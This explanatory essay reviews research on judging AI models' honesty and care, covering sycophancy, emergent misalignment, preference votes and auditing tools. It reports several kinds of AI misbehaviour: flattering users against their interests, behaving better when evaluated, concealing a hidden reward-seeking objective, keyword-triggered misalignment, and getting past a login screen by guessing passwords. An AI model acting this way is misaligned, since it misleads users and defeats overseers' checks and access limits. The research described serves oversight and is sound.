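A company that offers a chatbot can also use written instructions to change how kind it seems. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 500 chatbots from a single model, GPT-4o, using a few adjectives to tell each one to be extremely high or low on one Big Five trait. Then 500 people each did a task with one chatbot, such as a job interview or planning a trip, and rated its personality from 1 to 5. In the job interviews, people rated the chatbots told to be agreeable 4.20 for agreeableness and those told to be disagreeable 1.57.

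Agreeableness was the hardest quality to judge in Carney and colleagues' films of students, but the easiest to recognise in these chatbots, because a chatbot told to be unkind is unkind from its first message. This doesn't make ordinary chatbots easy to judge, because nearly all their developers want them to be pleasant, and a pleasant manner mostly shows that the developers succeeded.

### The four steps with an AI target

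Suppose Ines gives an AI model twelve files of Owen's old accounts and asks for a summary. She wants to know whether the model is honest about its work. Funder's four steps apply to the model as they did to Tom in the shop, but the difficulties arise at different steps.

Suppose Ines asks a model to summarize twelve files. If all of them open normally, an honest model and a dishonest one may write the same summary, so she learns nothing about the model's honesty. She could learn something if two files were damaged, because an honest model would report the problem, while a dishonest one would make up the missing figures. Few conversations contain such a test. A model doesn't need money, so the closest thing it has to a temptation is a task where a misleading answer would look more successful than a true one.

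Friendly wording is especially weak evidence of good character. A pleasant manner revealed little about the 100 possible business partners. Training makes nearly all models pleasant, so Ines should infer even less from a cheerful summary.

An AI system can be much easier to judge than a person in terms of availability. If the system keeps a full record of its actions, Ines can check which files it opened, while Tom's till doesn't record what he does with his hands. Nobody can make Owen repeat his bad year, but a researcher can give the same damaged files to the same model thousands of times, starting a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carries over. If the model invents figures once in every 1,000 attempts, the researcher has a 95% chance of catching it at least once in 3,000 attempts.

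Models can be very consistent when the situation stays the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, giving each model each dilemma 20 times. Even when people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a model recommended the same option in more than 90% of its 20 answers on average.

But repeating one situation has the same weakness as watching a child fifty times in one classroom. It gives a precise measure of how the model behaves with those files and instructions, but the same model may behave differently when another company gives it another role. The model may also behave better if the files look like part of a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which models' answers to personality questions became more socially desirable once the models could infer that they were being evaluated.

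A full record also helps only if Ines reads it and draws the right conclusion. If she notices that the model summarised twelve files but opened only ten, she may assume it made an innocent mistake, because it has been so helpful.

### Available cues that people misread

People can miss strong evidence in a conversation they have just taken part in. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people worked in groups of three by text chat on a creative, ethical or analytical task. The researchers included one or two AI agents in many of the groups without disclosing it. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgments of whether a teammate was a human or an AI.

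Participants judged 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates to be AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Excluding "not sure" answers, they were right about 54% of the time. Someone who always answered "human" would have been right about 56% of the time.

The chats contained enough evidence for a computer model to pick out the AI 95% of the time in groups of two humans and one AI, compared with 33% for guessing. The model used features of the writing and its timing, and did as well without the timing. Participants mostly explained their judgments by general impressions of humanness, or by how fast, fluent or scripted a teammate seemed. The cues they relied on barely separated the AI agents from the humans. Participants also tended to take a conversational style as a sign of a human, although the AI agents wrote more conversationally than the humans in the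 mixed groups.

In Funder's terms, the cues were available, but people failed to detect them or used them wrongly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because they had one conversation and no feedback, while the computer model learned from chats labeled with the right answers. The model might also do worse with AI agents that write differently.

The participants were judging what their teammates were, not how honest they were, but they also rated how much they trusted them. AI agents that the researchers had set to be supportive scored 5.57 out of 7 for trust, while those set to disagree scored 4.87. Telling an agent to be supportive doesn't make it more truthful, so the difference in trust resembles the effect of Levine's honest demeanour, except that the researchers chose the demeanour.

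### Do models' self-ratings match their behaviour?

A model's self-rating is a weaker criterion than a person's, because training shapes it like the rest of the model's text, and the model usually has no record of its other conversations to base the rating on.

In Zou and colleagues' study, the correlation between chatbots' self-ratings and users' ratings was .58 for agreeableness and between .20 and .33 for the other four traits. The average of about .32 is close to the .36 that the researchers cite for people. But this comparison favors the chatbots, because the researchers had built large differences into them and the self-ratings largely repeated the instructions. In the job interviews, chatbots instructed to be outgoing rated their own extraversion at 4.86 and those instructed to be reserved rated theirs at 1.32, but users saw hardly any difference, rating them at 3.70 and 3.40.

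Differences that arise without such instructions are a harder test. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things that models do, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. This meant that a mismatch between answers and behavior could not be blamed on questions designed for humans. He put each question to 25 models 30 times and compared their answers with how 151 people and three AI judges rated the models' replies to everyday requests.

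People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-ratings correlated with people's ratings at only .09 on average. The correlation was highest for wordiness (.40), which is easy to see. Caution also seems to have been visible, since raters agreed well about which models were cautious, but self-rated caution correlated with their ratings at -.14. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are. With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise, but the average correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings remains below .2 even after allowing for uncertainty.

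His questionnaire did very well on the usual consistency checks. A model can therefore describe itself consistently but wrongly, and asking it again won't reveal the mistake.

Han and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. In one task, each model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would switch to agree. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyping, and whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, which is about what chance would produce. For the largest Qwen model, however, 82% of links ran in the expected direction. Instructions to be agreeable made models rate themselves as much more agreeable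 but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

This test may have been too hard. Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, and a model's traits could be linked to its behaviour in a different way from a person's. Much of the same team therefore tried narrower questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, or their attitude to it, and then gave them the task. They varied each model's settings and instructions slightly and checked whether its behaviour changed along with its stated intentions and attitudes. The table gives the average correlations.

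| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty about confidence** | .67 | .53 |
| **Giving in to the user's opinion** | .47 | -.07 |
| **Risk-taking** | .22 | .12 |
| **Avoiding stereotypes** | -.59 | -.66 |

Within one conversation, the first three results are comparable to the link between intention and behaviour in people. Answers to Big Five questions predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. But a model that has just stated an intention can still read that statement when it does the task, much as a player who has promised to cooperate remembers the promise. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, stated intentions no longer predicted whether models gave in to users. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between intention and behaviour across the tasks as a whole.

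The stereotype result is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on self-ratings, because the more strongly a model said it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were in both arrangements. The honesty result is more encouraging, but it covers only one part of honesty, how well a model handles its own confidence. A model could do well on this and still invent the contents of a damaged file.

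### Does a model have one character?

If a model's good and bad tendencies are correlated, a judge who discovers one learns something about the others. The best evidence that they are correlated comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's behaviour in one narrow area and then check for changes elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on matters unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what developers and users want.

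According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of writing the code must have made the difference. A teacher has a good reason to write unsafe code, but someone who gives it to a customer without warning is probably dishonest in other ways too.

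Later work suggests that models acquire such characters from the text they are first trained on. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined patterns of internal activity in four models and found that harmful training strengthened those related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single pattern in a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

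*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking one such group of patterns during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to a normal model also produced misalignment, so the link is more than a correlation, although the experiment used only one model.

Even training data with no harmful content can have this effect. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems (*Knowingly Wrong*, November 2026). Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong solutions, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurd ones. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sport had similar effects. The model's internal activity also shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

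The researchers think the misalignment comes from a conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. To test this, they trained models on false versions of 12 news facts, using either data that told the model to assert the falsehood or data that described a world in which it was true. The second kind of data produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the models misbehaved more when their internal activity still favoured the true version. If this explanation is right, training a model to state what it internally represents as false, which resembles dishonesty, also makes its behaviour worse in general.

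In people, by contrast, the HEXACO model of personality treats honesty and agreeableness as separate traits. These experiments show that training can push several tendencies in one AI model in the same direction, but they don't show that the two traits are more closely linked in ordinary AI models than in people. Finding out whether the more honest models on the market are also kinder would require comparing many models that nobody had deliberately trained to behave badly.

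There is also strong evidence that a model's behaviour depends on context. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model separately on six kinds of harmful material, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. If a single villainous character governed everything a model writes, the model would not identify itself as aligned unless that character was lying about itself.

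Kocielnik and colleagues found no consistency across separate conversations in how readily models gave in to users, but the models' stereotyping was almost perfectly consistent (.98). This pattern resembles the local traits that Doris sees in people. The 20% figure for emergent misalignment also means that the retrained model answered acceptably four times out of five, even on the questions the researchers had selected.

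The two sets of results are compatible if a model contains several sets of linked tendencies and the context affects which of them appears. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe, fit this account. The experiments produced models that were misaligned only when a prompt contained certain keywords or resembled the harmful training material. Mixing harmless examples into the training data, or training the model on harmless data afterwards, stopped the misalignment from showing up in general tests, but it still appeared on prompts like the harmful material. A tester could ask such a model thousands of general questions and find nothing wrong, yet the model could still misbehave when a customer's request resembled that material.

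## What do users' impressions reveal about an AI system's honesty and care?

Users' opinions may not be the best evidence of a model's character, even though users put it in far more situations than any tester could devise. In April 2025 OpenAI relied heavily on such opinions when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and it withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the later stages of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which might include correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth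 or their interests.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. It also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

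OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

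A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer soon after reading it. Suppose Leila tells a chatbot that she is going to resign by text message, and it praises her courage. She may well give the answer a thumbs-up. She will find out whether the advice was good when she needs a reference, but nobody will ask her to rate it again then. The expert testers had an advantage over Leila because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and spent a lot of time with each new version.

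### Flattery and trust

OpenAI could only guess which of its changes had caused the problem, and it did not measure how flattery affects users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines both how common flattery is and how it affects people.

They first compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models' reported rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points and would put their average at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit users can be mistaken, but the researchers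 got similar results when they used other people's judgments.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model instructed to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

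| | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Imagined quarrel (second experiment) | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that one was in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to make amends** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Quality of the answers** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Trust in the adviser's integrity** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| **Likelihood of asking it again** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

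The flattering model sided with users whatever they had done, so they had no good reason to trust its integrity more. Yet participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many people ask a chatbot about a quarrel because they want an outsider's view, and these participants thought they had received one.

The effects on trust were modest, and flattery may not explain all of them. The other version of the model disapproved of what people had done, so they may have rated it lower for criticising them. The study had no neutral version for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. The researchers also measured mostly what people intended to do about a quarrel, and did not follow up to see who apologised.

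*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, including one without special instructions. Each version took two tests. In one, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions and arguing for a wrong or different answer. In the other, the model judged 1,591 quarrels twice, once from each side's point of view, and the researchers counted how often it told both sides they were not in the wrong.

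| Instructions to the model | Correct after being challenged | Sided with both parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Put accuracy first** | 82% | 19% |
| **None** | 60% | 25% |
| **Be supportive, criticise gently** | 45% | 41% |
| **Agree with the user** | 9% | 63% |

All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody challenged them, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave in, not its general knowledge. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one version. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the version told to agree 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the one without instructions (3.73 against 4.26). The two flattering versions scored no higher than the uninstructed one, perhaps because it already agreed with people readily.

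Anyone who had chosen a model by these trust ratings would have ranked the most reliable version below the ordinary one. The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and nobody saw a model abandon a correct answer. The accuracy-first version may simply have sounded blunt.

People notice heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They generally recognised which replies were more flattering, and in most conditions they found the most flattering replies less warm than milder ones. Moderate flattery is therefore probably more likely to mislead people than heavy flattery.

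However, recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. Some of them saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But it had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and they felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

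### Trusting a model that agrees

Flattery combines praise with agreement, and agreement alone can raise trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

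The more people already favoured a proposal, the more they trusted a model that argued for it (correlation of .29) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (−.24). They also found a model that shared their opinion warmer and more competent. This resembles how shared tastes raised moral ratings of a stranger, although here the shared opinion was at least the subject of the conversation.

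Agreement can be a sensible reason for trust. A nurse who asks a chatbot ten questions about drug doses and gets answers she knows are right has learned something about its reliability. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose the model's opinion at random, so its agreement with a participant was no evidence that it was reliable or sincere.

Participants were also poor judges of how the model had affected them. They found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This may be partly because people who already agree have less to be persuaded of. Even so, a user who says a chatbot hasn't influenced her may be wrong.

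### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A warm manner is a weaker reason for trust than agreement, and it may even come with more errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

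The researchers tested the models before and after this training on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They added remarks to some questions, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a comment about feeling low. The table shows the average difference in errors between the warm models and the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
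|---|---|
| **Only the question** | 7.4 |
| **Admiration for the model** | 5.2 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
| **A wrong belief** | 11.0 |
| **A wrong belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives error rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in its main analysis was 7.4. That is still a lot for models that were originally wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models did worst when users sounded sad or mistaken, which is when people most need an honest answer. Their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, apart from a drop in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

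Any further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind and included a version trained on the chatbot's original replies, which had no special tone. That version lost about as much accuracy as the warm one. On common misconceptions, one of the models lost 9 points whether it was trained on the warm replies or the originals. When the training material resembled the tests, warm models lost much less accuracy. Shi and colleagues conclude that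 the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may have done more general damage, and several of their tests were multiple choice, which gives a model less room to soften an answer. Their explanation, that training does general damage, also doesn't easily account for the extra errors when users sounded sad, since such damage should not depend much on the user's mood.

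Their own results contain some evidence that constant warmth makes a model more likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. On a test of this, models trained to be warm about everything scored lower than models trained to suit their tone to the subject, in all six comparisons. Some of the differences were small, and the test had only 125 questions. But the results suggest that a developer can train a model to be kind to a grieving user without making it agree with false claims.

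Users can't tell from a model's warmth how accurate it is. Ibrahim and colleagues made models seem friendlier, but the models became less accurate, while Shi and colleagues made some seem more empathetic with little loss of accuracy. A user would notice the same kindness in both cases.

### What preference votes reward

One person's impression of a chatbot may be a matter of taste, so developers often collect thousands of impressions. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models publicly, and developers can also use such votes in training.

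Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined which traits voters reward. For each pair of answers, they used an AI judge to decide which one showed more of a trait, such as confidence, and then checked whether people had voted for that answer. They express the result as a strength from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait had no connection with the votes or hardly ever distinguished the answers. The table gives the strongest results from 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations.

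| Trait that voters favoured | Strength | Trait that voters disfavoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More structured formatting** | .17 | **More concise** | −.09 |
| **Longer** | .16 | **More evasive in tone** | −.07 |
| **More factually correct** | .11 | **Admits limits or uncertainty more** | −.05 |
| **More examples** | .10 | **Refuses to answer** | −.05 |
| **More confident** | .10 | **Ends with a follow-up question** | −.03 |

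If two answers always differed in confidence, a strength of .10 would mean that the more confident one won 55 votes in 100. Voters favoured correct answers only about as much as confident ones, and less than well-formatted ones. The figure for correctness may partly reflect style, because an AI judge decided which answer was more correct, and a confident tone could have influenced its decision. The traits also overlap, since a longer answer has room for more examples, so we can't tell from the table which traits voters cared about.

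An honest model should admit when it is unsure, but voters slightly penalised models for doing so. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the first admits its doubts and the second never does. If each voter has a 55% chance of preferring the second, it will win a majority of 100 votes about 82% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 votes more than 99.9% of the time. Extra votes cancel out differences in individual taste, but they make a shared error, like that of the colleagues who all overrated Owen, more likely to decide the result.

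Expert voters would help only a little. In another set of votes that Findeis and colleagues examined, experts favoured the same traits as non-experts, but less strongly. The preference for length had a strength of about .31 among experts and .37 among non-experts. Votes also tend to reward agreement. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on models' habits of speech, answers that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and training a model to earn such ratings can make it less truthful.

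A developer can also enter a more appealing version of a model in Chatbot Arena than the one it releases to the public. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick appeared there around the time the public version came out. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same questions and found the Arena version longer, more enthusiastic and more engaging in nearly every case. People who voted for the Arena version were judging a personality that users who downloaded the public model would not get.

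### What users notice and tests miss

Users' impressions can still reveal faults that a company has missed. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its monitoring, which included user feedback, revealed the problem within days of the release.

The number of users helps to explain this. Suppose a model encourages a dangerous delusion once in every million conversations. A tester who reads 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding an example. At the time of the update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, about 500 people would encounter the fault each week. Users also return to the same chatbot for months and tell it about their marriages and illnesses, and few tests imitate this kind of use.

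A complaint is often better evidence than a rating. A thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer, and a company usually averages it with millions of other ratings, so a few terrible answers hardly change the average. A user who complains may post the answer itself, and other people can then read it and try the same question without having to trust the user's opinion of the model's character.

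Some users also realize that constant praise is worthless. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes discussions in which people stopped trusting ChatGPT's feedback because it would support any position. But this loss of trust came up in only about 1.3% of the discussions studied. Some users valued the validation and said it had helped their mental health.

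Users complain only about the faults they recognise. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it, just as a victim of romance fraud doesn't go to the police while she still believes the scammer loves her. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a model has become more honest, or that its errors have become harder to spot.

### Which qualities can users judge?

Users are good judges of whether a chatbot was polite and whether they could follow its explanation, because both depend largely on how its words came across to them. They can also usually tell whether it treated them with respect, though disagreement may affect this judgment. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to be respectful, but people still rated it lowest for respect.

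Truthfulness is harder to judge because a clear explanation can be false. Users can check answers about subjects they know well, but they mostly ask about things they don't know, so they are least able to judge a model's honesty when they rely on it most. They discover some other errors later. If a chatbot gives Leila the wrong time for a train, she will find out at the station, but if it misstates her right to sick pay, she may accept less than she is due and never learn of the mistake.

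Other failings don't show in any single conversation. Naveed and Fain asked their versions for feedback on the same pieces of work, with and without a remark from the user. When the user claimed to like the work, the version without special instructions gave more favourable feedback than it did without the remark in 95% of the comparisons where one response was clearly more favourable. When the user claimed to dislike it, the figure was 2%. If Leila says she is pleased with her poem and the chatbot calls it moving, she can't see what it would have said if she had called the poem a failure. Two flatmates who each ask about the same quarrel may both hear that they did nothing wrong, and will find this out only if they compare answers.

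Users also can't judge what a model does out of their sight, such as whether it opened all twelve of Ines's files, or how it behaves when its instructions come from a company that wants to sell something.

Care for users depends partly on how a model makes them feel, which they know better than anyone. It also depends on whether the model serves their interests, which may become clear only later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI can make people's interactions with each other less satisfying over time. A user who feels cared for in every conversation with a chatbot may not connect this change with it, and may think her friends have become difficult.

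Developers could learn more about a chatbot's honesty and care by asking users what happened after a conversation. A month later, Leila can say whether she regrets resigning and whether she received the sick pay the chatbot told her to expect, even though she can't say whether it has good character.

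## What can be learned by reading an AI system's transcripts?

Leila sees only her own conversations with a chatbot, and Ines sees a summary of her files but not the work behind it. A transcript can contain both what an AI system wrote and what it did, including which files it opened. Kim's judges predicted unethical behaviour from written answers alone. A tester has more freedom than an interviewer because she can put a model in a situation where a lie would make its work look better, then read the transcript to see what it did.

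Writing such situations by hand and reading every result takes a lot of time, so researchers now leave much of this work to AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a free testing tool called Petri. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will lie to hide a mistake." An AI auditor then plays the user, makes up documents and tools for the model under test, and can go back and try another approach if the first fails. An AI judge scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy to help people decide which transcripts to read. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that other companies will see the results as neutral.

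One set of Petri tests shows why it helps to vary a scenario. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company on their own initiative, which could look like moral courage. But models sometimes did the same when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story. Someone who had read only the transcripts about real wrongdoing would probably have overestimated the models' concern about harm.

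### From a description to a score

Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encourages users' delusions. In the first stage, an AI model reads her description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out in more detail what counts as encouraging a delusion. In the second, it invents scenarios, such as a man who believes that he and his dog communicate by telepathy. In the third, an AI model plays the man and talks to the model under test, in this case for five turns. Finally, an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour.

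Gupta and colleagues count a conversation as showing the behaviour if it scores 7 or more. If 12 of 100 conversations reach 7, the model's rate is 12%. This rate is mainly useful for comparing models under similar conditions. It doesn't measure how often the model encourages delusions in ordinary conversations, because the simulated user was trying to bring the behaviour out.

The researchers checked the AI judges by scoring 40 transcripts themselves. The Spearman correlation with their scores, which measures how similarly two judges rank the transcripts, was .86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and .75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Helzer and colleagues' study, agreement between two informants about a person's honesty was only .09. But those informants had seen different parts of the person's life and had to sum up a whole trait, while the researchers and the AI judges read the same transcripts and looked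 for one defined behaviour.

The .86 correlation may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and they refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' earlier mistakes. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .75 to .92.

Agreement with human readers is still a form of consensus. To create a test with a known answer, Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering users or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid these instructions from the AI judge. Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often as the instructed one.

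The results depended on which AI model played the user. The model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. Similarly, Letzring found that good judges seemed to get other people to reveal more of themselves.

Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a model finished a task, because the AI judge may not be able to tell. For example, an AI judge that reads a neat summary of Owen's accounts can't recognise invented figures unless it also has the accounts. Bloom also simulates files and tools instead of using real ones.

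### What one developer reported

Developers publish results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the company's automated audit, the model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

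The detailed results are more informative than the overall ranking. The model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, the fault Ines would worry about most. But it was less honest than recent Claude models under pressure. When instructed to lie, it complied more often if the lie seemed to do little harm. A single honesty score would have hidden this difference, which is another reason to measure narrow traits, as Sun and Schwitzgebel advise.

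Records of actions can reveal habits that would never come up in a chat. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password. Every Claude model in the test tried to guess the password in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 tried more drastic ways around the login screen in about 20% of trials. Anthropic had found that some of its training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing.

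Most people would think badly of a new employee who guessed passwords. The transcript doesn't show whether the model ignored a boundary it recognised or had simply learned that such tasks require guessing. Its motive matters for judging its character, but less for deciding whether to let it work on a system with a locked account, because the transcript is good evidence that it will try passwords there too.

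### Four teams and a hidden objective

The instructed models in the Bloom experiment showed their odd behavior openly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that a model had learned to hide.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents about these flaws, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this aim.

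Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not discover the objective.

A user might notice symptoms in conversation, such as chocolate in a recipe that didn't need it, but this would look like a harmless quirk, and the model had learned not to explain it. In terms of Funder's model, the behaviour was available and easy to detect, but hard to use correctly without knowing what connected the oddities.

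In later work, the researchers learned more from text alone by having the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. The model had been trained to conceal information only in its role as an assistant, and in the user's role it disclosed information that it otherwise withheld. An interviewer can't make a job applicant forget to keep his secrets by having him answer as somebody else.

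The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how often auditors who rely on conversation would fail. It also can't separate the value of seeing inside the model from the value of seeing its training data, because the successful teams had access to both. But it shows that several days of skilled questioning can fail to uncover a model's consistent aim. Ordinary users have less time and skill than the fourth team, and no reason to suspect a hidden aim.

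### Mistakes that AI judges make

An AI judge can read thousands of transcripts, but it may make the same mistake in all of them. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) made two chatbots from one model, told one to be introverted and the other to be extroverted, and had them answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". An AI judge, Google's Gemini, then labelled each answer as an introvert's or an extrovert's.

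The judge labelled most answers from both chatbots introverted, and used the extrovert label only slightly more often for the extroverted one. But the extroverted chatbot wrote longer answers and used emojis in every conversation, and a human expert could see the intended personality in most conversations. The judge most often justified its labels by saying that an answer gave a detailed explanation. Any expert on a poem would give detailed explanations, so the judge seems to have mistaken part of the task for a sign of personality.

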